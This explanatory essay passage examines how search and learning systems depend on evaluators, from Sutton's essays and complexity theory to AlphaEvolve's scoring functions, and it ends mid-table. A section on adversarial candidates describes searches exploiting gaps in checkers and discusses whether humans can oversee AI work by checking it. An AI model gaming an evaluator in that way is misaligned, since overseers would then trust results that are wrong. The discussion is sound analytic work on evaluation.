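# Can general search and learning methods work when the evaluator is as hard as the task?

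## What do search, learning and evaluation each contribute?

A general search method solves a problem by producing many possible answers, scoring each one and keeping those that score well, with little built-in knowledge of the particular problem. Chess programs choose their moves this way, as do many current systems in which a language model writes code and a set of tests determines which version is kept. The *generator* proposes *candidates*, which can be answers, programs or designs. The *evaluator* scores candidates, or accepts or rejects them. It can be a proof checker, a simulator, a suite of software tests, another model or a person, and many researchers call it a "verifier". The cycle usually repeats, with new candidates made by varying those kept in the last round.

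People use this loop for search or for learning. Suppose a programmer needs a function that sorts dates written in several formats. In search, a language model writes a hundred versions, a computer runs the tests on all of them, and the programmer takes one that passes. This yields one good answer but leaves the model unchanged, so it will be no better at the next problem. In learning, a training procedure uses the hundred scores to adjust the model's internal numbers, so that it becomes more likely to write code resembling the versions that passed and less likely to write code resembling the failures. Training a system this way, on its own attempts and the rewards they receive, is called reinforcement learning. Afterwards the model may need only three attempts at a similar problem instead of a hundred.

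Search uses computation when a question arrives, learning uses it beforehand, and strong systems tend to do both. In either case, the generator determines which candidates are considered, and the evaluator selects among them. If a function that mishandles leap years passes every test, search may return it, and training will make similar functions more likely.

### Sutton on computation and verification

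*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known case for general methods. Drawing on 70 years of AI research, Sutton argues that general methods that exploit computation beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject, and by a large margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling price of computation. Researchers mostly work as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case almost the only way to improve a program is to build in what experts know. This helps at once but then plateaus, and before long someone with far more computation overtakes it by search or learning, the two methods that Sutton thinks can keep improving as computation grows. He grants that building in knowledge and exploiting computation need not conflict in principle. In practice, he thinks, they compete for researchers' time, and researchers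 grow attached to the knowledge they have put in.

The chess program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same course about 20 years later, but also learned from self-play. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat entries built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only methods of discovery, rather than what people have already discovered.

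All of these cases had an undisputed evaluator. The rules of chess and Go determine who won. Researchers can score a speech recogniser against human transcripts and an image classifier against human labels. Sutton does not discuss where such scores come from in his essay, and for these subjects he hardly needed to. But his argument rests on the falling price of computation, and cheaper computation lets a system generate more candidates while improving evaluation only where a computer can do the evaluating.

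*Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) proposes a "verification principle", which limits the knowledge that an AI system can build up and keep correct to what it can check without human help. If it can't do the checking, people have to find and fix its errors, and the system can grow no larger than they can monitor and understand.

A system can meet this standard at one level and fail it at another. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Kasparov, checked each possible move by searching the positions that might follow, so nobody had to tell it which move to make. But it could not search to the end of the game, so it used a formula to score the positions where its search stopped. Its engineers had to tune that formula because the program could not check it, which shows that an evaluator can itself need evaluating. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, did assess and improve its own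 scoring function, and Sutton counted this as a major strength. He added that planning programs almost always rely on unchecked assumptions about what each action will lead to. Such assumptions are safe for a chess move but less safe for a plan to take a colleague a bagel, because she may not be in her office.

In a companion note dated one day earlier, Sutton (2001) explained why so few systems could verify what they knew. Knowledge often takes far more work to check than to write down. To check that there is a book on the table, a robot needs at least the sights and touches involved in picking it up. To check that the lunchroom is one floor down, it needs routines for finding the stairs, getting through doors and recognising a lunchroom. Even a robot with all those routines may have no test of whether it has arrived, which Sutton thought was typical of robotics at the time. A robot that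 mistook something for a doorway and failed to get through it would keep making the same mistake until a person stepped in.

In 2026 Sutton applied the idea to science. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports a talk in which he described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, which means generating different options, testing them and continuing to use what works. He sees the same process in evolution, planning and reinforcement learning. In his account, a model that has only learned to imitate examples produces plenty of variation, but it has no way to identify an output that is both new and good, so that output is lost. The systems he named as having this evaluation step include the Go program AlphaGo, the theorem prover AlphaProof and the programming agent Claude Code.

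Claude Code fits awkwardly on that list because a language model writes its code. The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) argues that Sutton's claim holds only for a language model on its own, because connecting the model to a compiler, tests or an outer search procedure gives the whole system an evaluation step. That seems right, but it does little to weaken his argument, which was about models that do not evaluate their own output as they run. The question then becomes whether a given task has an evaluator to connect the model to. According to The Decoder, it is an open question how far such systems can go beyond programming, games and other clearly testable work.

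In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton what a scalable method looks like. Sutton answered that one tries things and sees what works, but that a goal has to come first: "Without a goal, there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse." Patel objected that models given further training with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and asked why the same approach couldn't extend to other fields. Sutton agreed that a system can have the goal of finding a proof in mathematics, but distinguished this from the empirical world, where a system must first learn what its actions lead to.

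Sutton has also changed the emphasis of the bitter lesson when discussing language models. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls them both a positive and a negative example of it, because they make use of enormous computation but also depend on a finite stock of human writing. He also returns to his 2001 question of what keeps a system's knowledge correct. For a language model, he says, people do this in the last stages of training and then freeze the model. His description is about right where no automatic check exists, but it omits the tests, proof checkers and other automatic checks that now supply part of the reward in training.

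### Three ways for an evaluator to be hard

A *specification* states what a correct result must do, in ordinary or formal language. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. One of Sutton's examples from 2001 shows how easily a proxy can replace the goal. He suggested that a robot could check its idea of a chair by trying to sit and measuring its success. The robot could then improve its recogniser unaided, but a low wall also passes the test, so the robot ends up with a recogniser for what Sutton called a "sittable thing". For someone who wanted chairs, the low wall is a *false acceptance*, a wrong candidate that the evaluator passes. A bar stool too tall for the robot would be a *false rejection*, a right candidate that the evaluator fails.

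An evaluator can be hard in several ways. It is hard to write when nobody can state exactly what a good candidate is. It is hard to run when each score takes a lot of money, time or computation. It is unreliable when it often accepts bad candidates or rejects good ones. These difficulties often occur together, but they are separate, and fixing one can create another.

In chess, the rule for who has won takes a few lines to write and is always correct. Using it to judge a move in the middle of a game would mean playing out every possible continuation, which no computer can do. Deep Blue's engineers instead used a scoring formula that is quick to compute but sometimes wrong. Herbert Simon had already described this trade-off in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). He wrote that the "best move" is well defined in principle, but that a real program has to maximise some approximate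 function, and the move that does so may be far from the one that wins.

Simon's larger subject was the difficulty of writing an evaluator at all. His first requirement for a well-structured problem is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a process by which a machine could apply it. Proving a theorem in formal logic meets this requirement if a mechanical proof checker exists. An architect designing a house starts without a definite criterion, and relevant considerations keep turning up late in the work, some of them by accident. Simon thought that most problems start out this way and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a solver. He did not think this put them beyond AI, and he expected familiar methods to go a long way towards solving them. But he conceded that much of the effort goes into structuring a problem, and only part into solving it afterwards.

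### A Sudoku and a clinic

The solution to a Sudoku is a nine-by-nine grid in which every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. The evaluator checks these 27 groups and confirms that the grid still has the digits printed in the puzzle. Without that last check, it would accept any valid grid, and nearly all valid grids are wrong answers to the puzzle. A beginner can program the evaluator in an afternoon. It runs in far less than a second and, barring a bug, makes no mistakes, so a search procedure can try as many grids as its computer allows and trust the first one that passes. Finding the solution may take much more work than checking it, and complexity theorists study this gap for problems in general.

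Some parts of a clinic's appointment system are as easy to check as a Sudoku. A test can confirm that two patients never hold the same slot with the same doctor, or that a cancelled slot becomes free again. It is harder to check whether the whole system works, because it is not obvious who could define "works". Schmitz, Comis and Büsing (2026), in *Robust mask-based appointment scheduling in primary care practices*, want such a system to let patients keep the same doctor, see that doctor promptly and spend little time in the waiting room, and to spread the doctor's work evenly even when demand is uncertain. Prompt care and continuity conflict whenever a patient's own doctor is busy and another is free. Someone with an infected cut and someone with a long-standing heart condition can reasonably disagree about how many days to wait for a familiar doctor, and the receptionist, the doctors and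 the health ministry may have other views. Someone who has never solved a Sudoku can write a Sudoku checker, but anyone who could settle these trade-offs would already have done a good part of the system's design.

Testing the system directly in a clinic would also be slow. A fair trial would last months, because a quiet fortnight in June is poor evidence of how the system would perform in January. Some effects take even longer to appear. The Health Foundation's *GP waiting times* (2019) links continuity of care to fewer hospital admissions for some common conditions, which nobody could observe in the first week. Testing a thousand designs one after another in a single clinic, at three months each, would take 250 years.

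Simulation is the usual solution, but people still have to evaluate the simulator. Schmitz and colleagues used mathematical optimisation to design weekly templates that divide a doctor's hours between booked patients and walk-ins. They then compared the templates with five scheduling systems from earlier research in a simulated practice, counting overtime, idle time, failed appointment requests and rejected walk-ins. Their templates halved the failed requests and cut the rejected walk-ins to a third. The simulation automatically evaluates part of the problem, but it assumes, among other things, that there is a single doctor and that patients never leave for another practice. Under those assumptions every patient sees the same doctor whatever the template, so no design can score badly on continuity. In Sequoia Capital's podcast, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder, makes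 a similar complaint that engineers have to notice where the simulators used to train self-driving cars differ from real driving, and then fix them.

England's health service has run something close to a trial of what a test would miss. In 2000 the government set a target that patients should be able to see a GP, or family doctor, within 48 hours, and backed it with financial incentives. The target was easy to write down, and practices supplied the figures themselves. By 2005 those figures showed 99.9% of patients able to get an appointment in time, while only 74% of patients reported being seen within 48 hours. The two numbers measure slightly different things, since a patient offered an appointment within 48 hours may choose a later one, but the Health Foundation also judges the practices' data unreliable. Some practices held back advance slots to hit the target, and patients then had trouble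 booking more than three days ahead. Patients at practices that used the recommended booking model got slightly faster appointments, were about as satisfied as other patients, and may have been less likely to see the doctor they preferred.

Practices looked for ways to raise one number, though not with a search algorithm, and some of the ways they found made the service worse. A second target for advance bookings, which Scotland used, might have closed that particular gap. Tim Gardner, who wrote the Health Foundation's account, thought it would still fall well short of what patients care about. That includes the time and place of the appointment, the choice of doctor and whether the two meet in person, and patients differ considerably in how much of one they would give up for another.

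## Is checking an answer easier than finding one?

A Sudoku is harder to solve than to check, and so are many other problems. Michael Sipser, a mathematician at MIT, introduces this idea with multiplication, according to MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021). Most people can work out 7 × 13 in their heads, and a computer can multiply two 97-digit prime numbers almost instantly. Recovering the two primes from their product is far harder, but anyone who finds them can convince everybody else by multiplying them.

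### Quick checks and the class NP

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the length of the input. Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its steps grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Exponential growth is much worse, because each extra symbol multiplies the work.

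P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The check must also reject every certificate when the correct answer is "no," a condition that Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* includes in its definition. Deciding whether a partly filled Sudoku grid of any size can be completed is a problem in NP, and a completed grid is the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a computer can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself.

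The P versus NP problem is the question of whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. In *P vs. NP for Dummies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson puts it informally as whether there are situations where trying an exponential number of possibilities one by one is essentially the best anyone can do. Most computer scientists think there are, which would mean that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

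NP contains only problems whose answers can be checked quickly and reliably. A proof that P and NP differ would show that finding an answer is harder than checking one for some of these problems, but it would leave open how hard it is to check anything else. A proof that they are equal would make finding an answer easy, at least in theory, wherever a quick check exists, but it wouldn't provide a way to check whether a clinic's appointment system works well.

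*Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) separates the formal problem from the looser idea that people can efficiently compute whatever they can efficiently verify. On the looser reading, AI and other advances have already delivered most of the benefits of P = NP without breaking cryptographic codes. This is possible because the formal problem concerns the hardest cases at every size, and many cases people care about are easier.

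### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the standard example of a problem in NP. Suppose a manager is drawing up a rota under conditions such as "Ann works on Monday, or Ben does not work on Monday, or Cem works on Tuesday". Each condition joins at most three statements with "or", and the rota must satisfy every condition. With $n$ possible shifts, such as Ann working on Monday, there are $2^n$ possible rotas, but checking one takes a single pass through the conditions.

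Theorists care about 3-SAT because a computer can translate any problem in NP into it in polynomial time. An efficient method for 3-SAT would therefore be an efficient general search method for every problem in NP. Theorists call a problem in NP with this property NP-complete. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently discovered that such problems exist, and Richard Karp then showed that many familiar problems are also NP-complete.

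For 100 statements, trying every combination takes about $10^{30}$ attempts. Researchers had found much better methods by August 2026. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)* (2026) lists the record at that time as about $1.307^n$ steps for $n$ statements, or some 400 billion for 100 statements, ignoring smaller factors. The work still grows exponentially, with each extra statement adding about 31%.

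In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that nobody could keep lowering that percentage towards zero. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ time. Hundreds of later results about the difficulty of other problems assume it.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

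$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so the extra work per statement shrinks towards zero as problems get larger. This means 3-SAT does not need exponential time. The new running time is still far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

The saving also grows extremely slowly with problem size. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) uses a slightly sharper bound, whose exponent is a constant times $n/\sqrt{\log n}$. Ignoring the constant and taking logarithms to base 2, the square root divides the exponent by 10 only once a problem has $2^{100}$ statements. With the constants included, problems must be much larger before there is any benefit. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates that no algorithm of this design beats the older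 methods on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ statements, a number with some 1,800 digits. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expects almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences.

The consequences for theory are larger, but they vary by problem. Problems that researchers can translate into 3-SAT without making them much bigger now have faster algorithms too. One is vertex cover, which asks for a small set of points in a network that touches every link. But *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes several related problems that have not benefited so far, most of them because the chosen points must also form one connected piece. The natural way to express that requirement in 3-SAT takes on the order of $n \log n$ statements instead of $n$, which cancels the speedup.

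Many of the old hardness results still hold in a weaker form. Brunner and colleagues show this using a hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict. Under this hypothesis, 3-SAT cannot be solved in $2^{n^{0.99}}$ steps, or with any other fixed power of $n$ below 1 in the exponent.

Strassle's own result limits how much harder finding an answer can be than checking one. The formal model of guessing an answer and then checking it is a nondeterministic machine, an imaginary computer that can guess as it runs and accepts if some series of guesses succeeds. If the machine runs for $t$ steps, trying every series of guesses can take a number of steps exponential in $t$. Strassle proves that an ordinary computer can do the same job in $2^{O(t \log\log t/\sqrt{\log t})}$ steps. This bound applies to everything that a machine can guess and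 check, but its exponent still grows with $t$, the number of steps the guessing and checking take.

Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its proof on 16 October, and that OpenAI checked it the next day with a strict evaluator, Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. Impagliazzo said in The Standard's interview that the same researchers used to do both the glamorous work of solving problems and the less glamorous work of verifying and explaining the solutions. He now expects AI to do most of the solving and people to do the verifying and explaining, "until next year, when AI progresses further".

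### Levin's universal search

Levin also found an algorithm that solves any problem with a checkable answer, and that no other algorithm can beat by more than a constant factor. In his account, *Hardness of Search Problems*, he recalls that the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov thought this result was too abstract and straightforward to publish. Kolmogorov agreed to support the paper if Levin added his results on universal problems, which Levin thought were of narrow interest. Those results became one of the foundations of complexity theory.

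The algorithm needs a problem, such as a large number to factor, and a way to check the answer, such as multiplying the proposed factors.

1. List all possible programs, written as strings of bits. Most of them do nothing useful.
2. Run them all in parallel, and give each a share of the computer's time that halves with every extra bit of length. A program of length $l$ gets a share of $2^{-l}$.
3. Whenever a program produces an output, check it, and charge the time for the check to that program's share.
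4. Stop at the first output that passes.

A computer that runs one step at a time can run several programs by switching between them. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a simple variant, taken from a textbook, that numbers the programs and runs them in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 and so on. The first program gets half the steps, the second gets a quarter, and each later one gets half as many as the one before it.

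Somewhere in the list is a program that solves the problem well. Nobody has to know which one it is. If it has length $l$, the search finishes within about

$$2^{l} \times (\text{running time} + \text{checking time})$$

steps, because the program and its check get one step in every $2^l$. Levin, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, stated the result as a running time that is optimal up to multiplication by a constant, plus an amount comparable to the length of the input. The constant is the $2^l$, which depends on the program but stays the same however large the problem becomes.

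Suppose a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps and checking its output takes another 1,000. Since $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576, the search needs about 2 billion steps, or 2 seconds on a computer that performs a billion steps a second. If the check takes 1,000,000 steps instead, the program's length and running time stay the same, but the search needs about a trillion steps, or more than 17 minutes. The search takes about 500 times as long because it has to check wrong outputs as well as the right one. If the check were a three-month trial in a single clinic, testing the output of every 20-bit program would take about 262,000 years.

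A better generator can reduce the number of attempts, the first factor in this formula. If a language model writes the right program once in a thousand attempts, the average total falls to about 1,000 × (running time + checking time). That is 2 million steps with the fast check and a billion with the slow one. The search with the slow check still takes 500 times as many steps, however few attempts the model needs.

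An unreliable check can make the search stop at a wrong answer. Suppose that the shortest real solution has 20 bits, but a 12-bit program prints a wrong answer that passes the check. The 12-bit program gets 256 times as much computing time, so if both take equally long to run and check, the search will stop at the wrong answer long before it reaches the right one. A faster computer would only reach the wrong answer sooner. With no check at all, the programs would keep printing outputs, and the search would have no way to tell which one was the answer.

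Even with a perfect check, Levin's method has an enormous constant factor. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, notes that it may be extremely slow on problems that a program of about 10 bytes solves quickly. Most useful programs are much longer, but even 10 bytes are 80 bits, and $2^{80}$ steps at a billion a second take about 38 million years.

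Trevisan also gives a short argument that nobody can reduce the constant very far unless P = NP. For every 3-SAT problem that has a solution, there is a program that simply prints that solution. This program is only about as long as the problem, and it runs almost instantly. If somebody improved universal search so that its slowdown grew only polynomially with a program's length, it would find a solution to every such problem in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. A general method can therefore be optimal in Levin's sense and still be far too slow to use.

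### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search is a poor choice when checking an answer takes about as long as working it out. Hutter's example is multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers). The best check he knew of took as long as a fast multiplication method, and Levin search would have to repeat it for a huge number of wrong answers. Hutter's algorithm avoids this by checking programs instead of their outputs. It starts from a formal specification of what to compute, or from a slow program that already computes it, and looks for a faster program and a proof that the faster program always gives the same result.

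The algorithm runs three processes at once. The first gets 10% of the computer's time and goes through all possible proofs in order. Whenever it finds a valid proof that some program meets the specification within some time limit, it adds the program to a list. The second process, also with 10%, calculates those time limits for the given problem and keeps track of which program has the lowest. The third gets the remaining 80% and runs that program for 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on, switching whenever the second process finds one with a lower limit. The algorithm stops when a program finishes. It doesn't need to check the output, because the program has already been proved to meet the specification.

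For any program $p$ with a provable time limit $t_p(x)$ on input $x$, Hutter shows that the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate the limit itself. For many practical problems this calculation is quick, so on large enough inputs the algorithm is only about five times slower than the fastest program anyone could prove correct. The difficulty lies in $d_p$ and $c_p$. They do not depend on the input, but $d_p$ grows exponentially with the length of the program and its time limit, and $c_p$ with the length of the proof. A proof of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, already adds more than $10^{30}$ steps. Trevisan's argument applies here as well, since a program that prints a stored solution also has a short proof of correctness.

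Hutter's method doesn't need a quick test of each answer, but somebody has to write an exact specification, and the method can't use a correct program without a proof. As Hutter writes, "For poorly specified problems, Theorem 1 does not help at all."

### The halting problem and a dispute about checking

Both algorithms begin with a problem that somebody has already made checkable. In 2022 two researchers in AI alignment, John Wentworth and Paul Christiano, argued online about how common such problems are. They wanted to know how far people could delegate work to AI systems and rely on checking the results.

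Christiano thought that checking is much easier than producing in virtually every field of research and development. Computer scientists can recognise a good paper more easily than they can write one, and testing whether a quantum computer works is far easier than building it. He thought software is also much easier to check than to write, provided the reviewer can try it out, get clear explanations and have its author write good tests.

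Wentworth objected that the intuition comes from thinking about NP, a class of problems whose answers are easy to check by definition. His counterexample was the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program finishes or runs forever. Writing a program that finishes is trivial (for example, one that prints "hello"). Deciding whether somebody else's program finishes can be much harder, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single method gets it right for every program.

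For the proof, suppose that a program, H, could always correctly predict whether a given program finishes on a given input. A programmer could then write a second program, D, which reads the text of any program and uses H to predict whether that program finishes when it reads its own text. D loops forever if H predicts that the program finishes, and stops otherwise. When D reads its own text, it does the opposite of what H predicts. H's prediction is therefore wrong, so no such program can exist.

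Henry Rice extended this in 1953 to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. For example, no automatic evaluator can correctly decide for every program whether that program sorts dates properly. This rules out a perfect general-purpose evaluator for software, but an evaluator can still judge many programs correctly and give no verdict on the rest.

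Christiano answered that if he asks for a program that finishes and gets one he can't understand, he can reject it. He loses little by doing so, because a programmer who wants to satisfy him will write one that obviously finishes. He will reject some programs that would finish in order to avoid accepting ones that wouldn't.

Wentworth's example also compares two different tasks. The programmer chooses one example to make, while the checker must handle any example someone might submit. Similarly, it is easy to make a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes, but someone given only the product may find it very hard to confirm how many prime factors it has. If they are also given the two primes, they can confirm it quickly.

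Wentworth's second argument doesn't depend on the halting problem. He said that writing down exactly what a program should do is usually about as hard as writing the program. Judging expert work is similarly hard when most of the difficulty lies in knowing what to ask. A customer can see that software runs but may never think to ask whether another programmer could modify it next year. Wentworth also gave the example of choosing the best fridge by one's own long-term values. A shop has few enough fridges to compare them all, but he wouldn't know how to write the test. Complexity theory doesn't help with that, because it deals with questions already stated exactly. Christiano's rule about sending back unclear work doesn't help either, because the buyer is unclear about his own wishes, not about the fridge.

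### Claims about every input

Christiano also argued that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once pointed out, even if it was hard to find. A reviewer may read a program for days without noticing a security hole, but an attacker who finds it can demonstrate it by breaking in. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly after an explanation.

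One input on which a program fails is a short certificate that the program is wrong. A claim that the program is right on every input usually has no certificate that simple. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them a second would need 585 years to try them all. Co-NP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Theorists don't know whether it is the same class as NP, though most expect that it isn't.

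Eurasia Review describes a case where people needed both a short route and proof that no route was shorter. On 18 March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could confirm the length by adding up the distances, but proving that the trip was the shortest possible meant ruling out every shorter route. By June researchers had ruled out anything below 855,528 units, which left a gap of 69 units. In May 2004, after computation equivalent to about 85 years on one machine, they proved that Helsgaun's route was the shortest. Most people planning deliveries would have been happy with the June result, which showed that no route could be even 0.01% shorter.

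A software team that relies on Christiano's method will fix each flaw that someone reports and then ask for another. When nobody can find any more, the program may be correct, or the remaining flaws may just be too hard for those people to find. Wentworth pressed this point because a flaw that is very hard to recognise would rarely appear in anyone's list of examples. Christiano replied that one can study flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to notice, and see how the difficulty grows. Such a study would provide much better evidence than either of them had.

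### Candidates made to pass

Levin notes that researchers have found algorithms that are fast on average for a great many NP-complete problems, and that the worst cases may be extremely rare. Similarly, few everyday programs pose a serious halting problem. A checker that sees only ordinary work can therefore do well with imperfect methods.

An adversary can search for the uncommon cases. Wentworth thought that checking is most likely to be harder than producing when someone is trying to fool the checker, because the adversary needs only one gap and so the checker has to watch everything. Christiano agreed that this imbalance exists in computer security, but thought the checker regains the advantage once someone else, perhaps another AI system, has the job of finding the gap.

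A search procedure can produce the same effect without any intention to deceive. It tries candidates until one passes, so it will pick out whatever rare wrong answers the evaluator accepts. Rejecting everything unclear protects against confusing candidates but not against wrong ones that look clear, and a search that rewards clarity will also produce more of those.

Finding a gap is itself a search problem. *Finding Bugs in Short Proofs* (Li, Li and Ren, 2026) studies an extreme version, in which a true statement has no proof below a certain length and someone presents a purported proof shorter than that. At least one step must be invalid. Anyone can verify that a particular step is invalid by looking at it, so Christiano's claim that flaws are easy to confirm always holds here. But the searcher still has to find an invalid step, and can consult the proof only piece by piece.

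### Asking for a proof

A checker can shift some of that work onto the generator by requiring a proof with every candidate. Someone who submits a program that finishes must then also submit a proof that it finishes, which a computer can check line by line. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the evaluator rejects any program without a valid proof. Adversarial candidates are also much less of a worry, since a sound proof checker accepts no false proofs. Hutter's algorithm works on this principle.

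Requiring a proof makes the generator's job harder. Some correct programs have no proof, or none short enough to find, and the evaluator rejects them along with the wrong ones. AI has made finding proofs much easier. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP from 1979, and published a version of the proof that passed Lean's checks. The conjecture is that there is no efficient way to calculate the permanent, a quantity defined for a square grid of numbers, at least using only addition and multiplication. Proving it does not settle P versus NP.

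A proof checker cannot determine whether a formal statement is the one somebody cares about. NDTV notes that Lean confirms the statements written in the formal files, but a person still has to judge whether they capture what Anthropic's paper claims. A mismatch can be harmless. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version of OpenAI's refutation proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, but one that still refutes the exponential time hypothesis. Mathematical statements are often only a few lines long, so experts can compare them with what they meant.

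For an appointment system, most of the difficulty is in choosing what to prove. England's 48-hour target for seeing a GP would be easy to write in a formal language. But a booking program could meet that target by refusing to let patients book ahead, and a proof that it met the target could still be valid.

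## Where has search against an automatic evaluator worked, and what did the evaluator cost?

Search has succeeded most clearly on problems where a computer can calculate a score that people already trust. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, works on such problems by having language models rewrite programs and keeping the versions that score well. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, report results in pure mathematics, chip design and the running of Google's data centres, and describe their evaluators in enough detail to show what each one cost and how reliable it was.

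### How AlphaEvolve works

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function called `evaluate`, which runs a program and returns one or more numbers. Higher numbers are better. The starting program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps:

1. Take a program from a database of earlier attempts, plus a few others as inspiration.
2. Put them in a prompt, with their scores and any background the user has provided.
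3. Have a language model propose an edit to the first program, and apply it.
4. Run `evaluate` on the result.
5. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

If every edit started from the best program so far, the search could soon get stuck on small variations of one idea. The database therefore keeps good programs of different kinds and sometimes brings old ones back. When Novikov and colleagues instead gave the model the same starting program every time, the results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. The edits were written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and produced many of them, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally produced a better idea.

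The user can also split the evaluation into stages. Each new program first runs on a small case, which exposes most of the faulty ones, and moves on to harder tests only if it does well enough on the easier ones. Weak programs therefore take little compute to evaluate. However, a program whose strengths appear only on hard cases may fail an early stage and never reach them.

### Three evaluators

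The standard way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. A method Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. It wrote programs that search for multiplication methods. The evaluator ran each program from many random starting points and scored it on the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number.

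These programs calculate with decimals, so a method could look right while being slightly wrong. The evaluator therefore rounded every number in a method to the nearest whole or half number before checking it. A finite amount of exact arithmetic then shows whether the method gives the right product for every possible pair of matrices. Few evaluators are this good. This one takes little compute and makes no mistakes, and a lower count is exactly what the researchers wanted.

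AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for choosing which machine in Google's data centres should get each job. The choice matters because a machine that has run out of memory can't take new jobs, even if its processors are idle. The evaluator was a simulator that scored the formula by replaying past workloads. Google then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measured it in the data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The formula only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run the job, so a mistake in the simulator could have wasted capacity but not sent a job to a machine that couldn't run it.

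In the third problem, AlphaEvolve looked for better ways to cut large matrices into blocks when training Google's Gemini models. The evaluator timed programs on real chips. AlphaEvolve could change the blocks but not the arithmetic, so the answers stayed correct. Half of the matrix shapes guided the search, and the rest were held out for testing. The resulting rule made these matrix operations 23% faster on average than the experts' rule did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

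In another project, AlphaEvolve edited low-level code directly, where a mistake could change the output. The evaluator compared each version with the original on random inputs, a quick test that could miss a rare error. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct on all possible inputs. This check took more work, and they did it only for that version.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to a much wider range of problems, 67 in all. Each problem typically took no more than a few hours to set up. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the right field might have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

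A new record is not necessarily the best possible result. One of the problems is to fit 11 regular hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. *ImprovEvolve* (Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets, 2026) traces the record for the outer hexagon's side from 3.9434, found by people, to AlphaEvolve's 3.9301. Conventional optimisation software then reached 3.9249, and the paper's own evolutionary system reached 3.9245. At each step an evaluator could confirm that the hexagons fitted and that the side was shorter than before. Showing that 3.9245 is the minimum would take a separate proof, as with the round trip through Sweden.

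### Fewer candidates, costlier checks

AlphaEvolve's predecessor was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. It also evolved programs with a language model, but on a smaller scale. Novikov and colleagues compare the two as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
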